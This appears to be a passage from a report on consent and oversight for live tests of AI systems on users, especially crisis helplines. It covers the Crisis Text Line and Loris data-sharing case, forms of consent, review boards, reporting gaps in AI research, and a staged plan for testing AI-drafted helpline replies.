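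| California medical experiments law (1978) | Anyone running a medical experiment | Informed consent and a bill of rights | Not ordinary software tests |
| FDA rules | Clinical studies of medical devices | Informed consent and a review board, with exceptions | Not wellness products or most general assistants |
| Illinois AI therapy law (2025) | Anyone offering therapy; therapists using AI | Written consent when AI is used on recorded sessions | Exempts peer support; no rule on experiments |
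| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; requires disclosure and a crisis protocol | No rule on experiments |
| DETOUR Act (2019 bill) | Platforms with over 100 million users that run behavioral experiments | Informed consent and a review board | Not passed; would have left out small services |
| KOSA (Senate bill) | Platforms used by minors | Duty of care; the 2024 version also required parental consent for product research | In the Senate as of August 2026; minors only |
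| KIDS Act (House bill) | Platforms, chatbots and games used by minors | No duty of care | Passed the House in June 2026; minors only |

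## Consent and oversight standards for live AI tests

The law leaves most live tests of AI to the judgment of the organizations that run them. A company or charity that wants to do more than the law requires has to decide how to ask for consent, who should review the plan, and how to protect people who agree without understanding or never get a choice. Ethicists and a few companies have proposed standards, many adapted from medicine.

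### Terms of service: Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis. In February 2016 it was inviting academics with IRB-approved research to apply for access to its conversations, with identifying details removed. Its website promised never to share the data for commercial use ("Never ever ever"). Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that this promise had disappeared from the website by late July 2017. In November the charity's chief executive set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, and ran both organizations. In January 2018 the charity licensed its conversations to Loris. Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand how customers feel, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline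 ends data-sharing relationship*.

Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Three days later, Crisis Text Line ended it and asked Loris to delete the data, as the charity announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*. Its current chief executive, Trujillo, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that Loris did not access the data after early 2020, that the charity made no money from the relationship, and that the charity has never sold information that identifies anyone.

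Crisis Text Line's licensing of old conversations didn't change the help that people received, so it was not a live test. But the charity relied on the same kind of agreement as Facebook and Koko, and asked for it when people were least able to read it. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), a founding board member who had voted to create Loris, wrote that "A ToS is not consent" and that she had always known nobody would read the terms. She had hoped Loris would teach more people the skills that crisis counselors learn, but she would have voted against it had she known what she learned later.

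Users can learn from terms of service what an organization may do, but seldom what it is doing. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2025) treats starting a conversation as agreement to the policy and lets the charity share anonymized data "for any reason". Changes take effect as soon as the charity posts them. A user who read the whole policy could not tell whether the charity planned another arrangement like Loris.

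WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* considers whether a texter would keep texting if told plainly that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. This is a useful check on any hidden term. If people would leave once they were told about a term in one honest sentence, including it deep in a long agreement does not mean they have consented to it.

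Some uses of a crisis conversation may not need separate consent. boyd supported using past messages to train counselors and to improve the software that moves the texters at greatest risk to the front of the queue. Most texters would probably approve, because these uses help future texters. In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025), the editor of the journal that published Reierson's criticism, thinks the charity's main mistake may have been breaking its promise not to share data commercially. The privacy group EPIC (2022) holds that commercial use of such messages is wrong however thoroughly the charity removes identifying details.

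Children have even less protection from terms they can't be expected to understand. Crisis Text Line considers itself exempt from the federal law on children's online privacy because it is a nonprofit.

### From a notice to a signed form

A notice with an opt-out tells people that a test is under way and lets them leave. It suits harmless tests, because someone who misses the notice loses little. But a person in a panic may not read it and a child may not understand it, and the company will count both as willing. The opt-out also has to be easy to find. People can text "DELETE" to ask Crisis Text Line to erase their records, and boyd wanted counselors to know about the codeword because nobody in crisis would look for it in the terms. However, the charity can't take back anonymized data it has already shared.

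In opt-in testing, people join before they need help and can read about the test while they are calm. OpenAI's proposed alpha phase would work this way. The people who join may differ from those who don't, a problem that *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* also raises for hospitals. People may also have forgotten that they joined by the time they are desperate, so they need a reminder. One person can't opt in for another, as Koko's helpers in effect did for the people who received their messages.

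A short consent request at the moment of use gives people the facts when they matter most: what is being tested, what could go wrong, and that they can say no. The request fails if it keeps a person from getting help, so it should come after the help, as it could have in Koko's crisis trial. After the Loris affair, Crisis Text Line promised to look for ways to get consent "without creating barriers" to reaching a counselor.

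Full written consent tells people the most, and it suits a planned trial like Therabot's, where volunteers have time to read the form. It works badly in an emergency. It is also hard to use with minors, because federal rules on research with children normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. That can exclude a teenager who has told nobody at home, or whose parents are the reason they need help. A review board can waive parental permission under the rules when it would not be a reasonable protection, as with neglected or abused children, if the researchers protect the child in some other way.

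### Lighter consent for accepted treatments

Doctors often have two accepted treatments and no good evidence about which is better. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass (2014), in *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care*, argued that researchers should be able to compare some of these treatments without formal written consent. Suppose a clinic's doctors prescribe either of two common blood-pressure pills, mostly out of habit. If a computer chooses the pill instead, the patient faces much the same risks. The doctor might briefly explain this and let the patient refuse, without requiring a signed form.

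The Incidental Economist's *Quote* reproduces a warning that it will "often be unethical" to randomize patients without written consent in advance. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass make exceptions only in a mature "learning health care system", one that studies its own routine care to improve it, and only with strong ethical oversight. Some studies there could use a streamlined process, and others might not need patients' consent at all.

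*Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of the debate, describes two intermediate forms of consent. In "targeted" consent, the doctor explains the study aloud and the patient signs. "Integrated" consent is entirely spoken.

The best argument for lighter consent is that routine practices that have never been tested also hurt people. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, a report on a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, gives the example of preventable cardiac arrests among emergency patients, a pattern nobody noticed until a trial called PREOXI. Most people at the workshop thought at least some trials comparing existing treatments could go ahead under a waiver of consent.

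Whether this is convincing depends on what consent is for. Most writers in the review treat it as protection against the extra risk of research, so they see little need for it when there is no extra risk. Others hold that people have a right not to be experimented on without their agreement, even when the risk is low. The second view seems too strict for a test comparing two interchangeable pills, but it is harder to dismiss when the test involves what someone hears in a crisis.

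Few live AI tests would qualify for lighter consent. A helpline that compared two opening messages its counselors already use would come close. Koko's test would not qualify, because its GPT-3 drafts were new and *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* treats consent as essential in randomized trials of novel technologies. TikTok's holdout would not qualify either, because the company was comparing a safeguard with its absence. The proposal for lighter consent also assumes that patients benefit from what the system learns. A company that has no outside reviewers and keeps its results private can't claim lighter consent just because its A/B tests resemble the trials the proposal covers.

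### Who reviews the plan

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University board | Fairly high, though the university gains from research | Often weeks | May judge only the university's part of a joint study |
| Commercial board | Outside the company, which pays the fee and can go elsewhere | Often faster than a university | Sees only what clients submit |
| Internal company review | Low | From seconds to weeks | The company sets the rules and can overrule the reviewers |
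| Regulator | High | Up to 30 days for a test plan under the EU's AI Act | Has no authority over most chatbot tests |
| Affected community | High | Varies | Usually has no power to stop a test |

The speeds are rough estimates, except for the EU's deadline. How well boards protect people is also uncertain. HHS published the agenda of a workshop on measuring their effectiveness, which lists sessions on compliance checks, accreditation and peer review. These methods mostly measure whether a board is run properly.

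Most university boards also have a narrow task. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that they judge harm to the people in a study, not to society. Its authors set up a second panel for AI projects at Stanford, and researchers can't receive money from a major university grant program until they complete the panel's review. This gives the panel influence that Zurich's committee, which could only advise, did not have.

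Companies can set up their own institutional review boards (IRBs). An insider account in Issues in Science and Technology (2019) describes a research firm that had no board until 1994, when a federal client insisted on ethics review for a small project. The writer's boss told him to find out how an IRB worked and create one quickly, and the two of them formed it from six staff members. Even with the outside member that federal rules require, a board made up mostly of colleagues is a modest check on a company's research.

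Facebook built a more elaborate system after its mood experiment. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, explains that every proposal went to a research lead trained in ethics, who could quickly approve tests such as changing a button's color. Proposals about particular groups or deeply personal subjects went to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy, who often consulted outsiders. All five had to agree that the benefits were clear and the team had dealt with the risks before the research could begin. The mood experiment would very likely have gone to this group. Sorting proposals by risk is sensible, but Facebook counted benefits to itself, and Jackman doesn't mention asking users for consent or publishing the group's decisions.

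Facebook's parent company, Meta, has a separate process for assessing the risks of new products. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from software. In most cases the team would choose whether to ask for a human review. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the executive in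 charge, describes the new system as faster and more accurate. Software may well be better than a tired reviewer at spotting a missing privacy setting, but neither software nor a product team rewarded for launching quickly is a good judge of whether a test on grieving people should happen at all.

Microsoft has gone further in one respect by maintaining a review board that has been registered with the federal government since 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. But the program serves teams doing academic research, so its existence doesn't show that anyone reviews ordinary product tests.

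An independent review board needs a written rule about which decisions must come to it, because it can't help with decisions nobody shows it. Crisis Text Line had an unpaid committee of outside academics and technology experts that vetted researchers' proposals, and Eysenbach still calls this approach exemplary. But apparently nobody consulted the committee about Loris. The committee reported to the charity's chief data scientist, according to Reierson, so it had little control over what it saw.

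A former volunteer did more than the committee to expose the conflict, which is a good reason to involve the people affected. Helplines could pay former users to advise them. These advisers would often know better than a lawyer how a consent message reads to someone in distress, although people who have recovered can't speak for everyone still in crisis.

### What AI researchers report, and whom nobody asks

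AI researchers often leave consent and review out of their papers. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, examined papers from two major conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, and found 838 that had collected data from people. By his summary, fewer than one in four of these gave details of ethical review, consent or payment. Elsewhere he puts it at fewer than one in three, and the totals in his table don't match its rows. Adding up the rows gives these figures:

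| Conference | Papers with participants | Reported independent review | Reported consent | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | 304 | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| AAAI, 2021–2023 | 534 | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| Both | 838 | 26% | 18% | 25% |

Researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, so the true rates are probably higher. The gap between the conferences is more informative than the average. Since 2021, NeurIPS has used a checklist that asks authors about research on people, which may explain part of the gap. If so, conferences can improve reporting with little effort by asking authors about consent and oversight.

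McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, adds accountability to the three Belmont principles because companies have far more money, legal help and publicity than the people they study. A participant with a complaint against a large company needs someone outside the company to take it to.

Linnet Taylor is more concerned with test subjects who never appear in a research paper. Her essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes how organizations have tried out biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, partly to look for uses for blockchain, a technology for keeping shared digital records. She also cites mobile phone companies that offer their African customers to firms wanting to test financial and biometric products, and families who get free housing in exchange for living in a permanent marketing experiment. Taylor argues that AI testing lacks the institutional checks that medicine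 acquired after its own scandals, and that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety.

Refugee camps show the limits of any kind of consent. If a family has to give fingerprints or use a new payment system to get food, even the best-written consent form doesn't make the choice free. An aid agency could offer the old system alongside the new one, at the same counter and with the same rations. If it can't, it should treat consent as unavailable and ask an outside body whether the test is justified.

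She proposes widening the definition of experimentation to include digital testing and making specific institutions answerable for it. Like the DETOUR Act, this would need a threshold to exclude trivial tests, which could be based on whether a test could hurt someone or whether the people in it can refuse.

### Safeguards that do not depend on consent

Screening at the start will miss some people, so the operator should keep checking during the conversation and move anyone who shows signs of danger back to the ordinary service.

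Human review protects people best when it happens before a message is sent, as long as the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree with the message. Staff who check messages afterwards, as Therabot's did, can only correct bad advice once the person has received it.

Large medical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group independent of the people running the trial. Its members review the results as they come in, which the researchers usually can't do, and recommend stopping if one group of participants is doing badly. A company could appoint a similar board for a risky A/B test and agree in advance to follow its advice. Otherwise, the people deciding whether to stop the test may be the ones about to launch the product.

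The monitors need a numerical stopping rule. A rule like "We will stop if we see harm" lets the company argue about what counts as harm after it has seen good engagement figures. The monitors also need reports of all adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during the test, whether or not the product caused it. If the company reports only the events it blames on the product, it takes over the monitors' job of judging the cause. Users should be able to report a problem by texting a single word, just as they can text "DELETE".

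An approval should name the model, its instructions and the group it will serve, and should lapse when any of these changes significantly. Under this rule, the change to Tessa would have required a new approval. *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), by the Harvard-affiliated MRCT Center with WCG, which runs a commercial review board, tells boards to ask for more information if a plan doesn't explain an AI system's stage of development, intended use and validation. It also notes that complete information may be unavailable when the algorithm is proprietary. A board can refuse a plan because of missing information, particularly if the supplier won't promise to announce changes.

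Finally, organizations should publish what went wrong in their tests. If one helpline doesn't disclose a mistake, another may repeat the experiment on its own users. A public register of tests, with results due by a fixed date, would make it harder to report only the successes.

### Delay, distorted results and secrecy

Companies object that review is slow, and delay can hurt people. If AI would halve the wait at an overloaded helpline, each extra week of review leaves callers waiting longer than necessary. This is a good reason not to send every change to a full committee, but a much weaker reason to skip review of the few tests that could cause serious harm. A board can approve a group of similar low-risk tests at once, as long as the organization stays within stated limits, and staff can run simulations while they wait for a decision on the rest.

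Disclosure can also change the result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, cite an experiment in which telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. The Zurich researchers worried about this effect too, but a helpline doesn't have the same concern, because it should also tell people about the AI after the test. If the benefit disappears when people know, the helpline needs to find that out before it releases the tool.

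The hardest objection to answer is that criticizing people who disclose their tests encourages secrecy, as the reaction to Morris's tweets may have done. Ethics review can have a similar effect. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues warn that placing burdens on research but not on practice encourages hospitals to redesign projects to avoid having them classified as research. A company can avoid that classification by not publishing its results.

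Critics could give organizations credit for openness, but this would not be enough, because a company that says nothing still avoids the argument altogether. This is another reason to base duties on the risk to users, not on whether a company publishes. Penalties for concealing a harmful test should also be much heavier than those for reporting one promptly. Secrecy also carries risks for a company, as TikTok found when its internal document reached the press.

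### A helpline tries out AI-drafted replies

Suppose a text helpline has 1,000 conversations a day and too few volunteers. It wants a language model to draft replies, which volunteers can edit, send or reject. The helpline adopts boyd's rule from Crisis Text Line, "augmentation not automation", which meant that software could help counselors but not hold the conversation. It introduces the tool in three stages.

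| | Simulated chats | Opt-in use | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Volunteers, and adults playing texters | Adults who agree; at first, nobody in immediate danger | Anyone who doesn't decline |
| Consent | Written | Short request after help has begun | Plain notice and an easy way to decline |
| Review | Quick check by an outside board | Full review by the board, with former users as advisers | Board approves release and later major changes |
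| Checking of messages | Staff read everything | Volunteer before sending; supervisor afterwards | Volunteer before sending; supervisors read a random sample |
| Reason to stop | Volunteers miss too many bad drafts | Fixed limit on serious problems | Fixed limit, or an unapproved change of model |

The simulated chats put no one in crisis at risk. The volunteers still need to consent because they are subjects too, as Reierson argues about his own messages at Crisis Text Line. The helpline mixes in some bad drafts, such as one praising a texter for skipping meals, and counts how many the volunteers send. It tells them beforehand that some drafts will be bad, but not which ones.

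According to Trujillo, Crisis Text Line has handled nearly 300 million messages in nearly 10 million conversations, or about 30 per conversation. If volunteers send half of those messages, a model drafting their replies for 1,000 conversations a day would write 15,000 drafts. Therabot's staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. At that rate, seven or eight drafts a day would be bad. If volunteers caught 80% of them, one or two a day would reach someone in crisis. If they caught 98%, about one a week would. The helpline should decide which rate it could accept before it sees the test results.

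In the opt-in stage, a volunteer answers the texter as usual, and then the helpline sends this message: "We're testing software that suggests replies to our volunteers. Half the people who say yes will get it. A volunteer checks every message, but mistakes can happen. Would you like to take part? You'll have a volunteer either way, and you can stop at any time." Someone who doesn't answer gets the ordinary service. The helpline randomizes only those who agree, so the two groups should be alike, although both may differ from the people who refused.

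Suppose 1,000 people agree, 500 in each group. Supervisors read every transcript without being told which ones involved AI. In the ordinary service they find a serious problem in 1% of conversations, so they would expect five in the AI group. The helpline agrees to stop the test as soon as that group has 11 serious problems. If the drafts make no difference, the chance of stopping by mistake is slightly over 1%. If they triple the rate to 3%, the chance of stopping is about 88%. The limit won't reliably catch a smaller increase or a much rarer harm, for the same reason that OpenAI's tests could miss rare crises. The helpline adds a second rule that if even one sent draft encourages self-harm, the test halts until the independent monitors have investigated.

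The test can't exclude young people and people in immediate danger forever, because they make up much of a helpline's work. Once the results in adults look good, the board could allow a small separate trial for these groups in which a supervisor approves every AI-drafted message before it goes out. The board would decide whether asking parents for consent would protect the minors or endanger them. If the helpline can't run that trial safely, it should leave the tool off for these groups at full rollout.

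At full rollout the drafts become part of the ordinary service, and the helpline no longer asks each person to join a study. It still tells texters about the software and lets them choose a volunteer who works without it. The contract bars the supplier from training on the conversations or changing the model without warning. When a new version arrives, staff repeat the simulated chats, and if the drafts differ noticeably, the helpline returns to opt-in use. It also returns to opt-in use before testing whether warmer drafts bring people back more often, because texters who accepted help with the wording of replies did not agree to that experiment.
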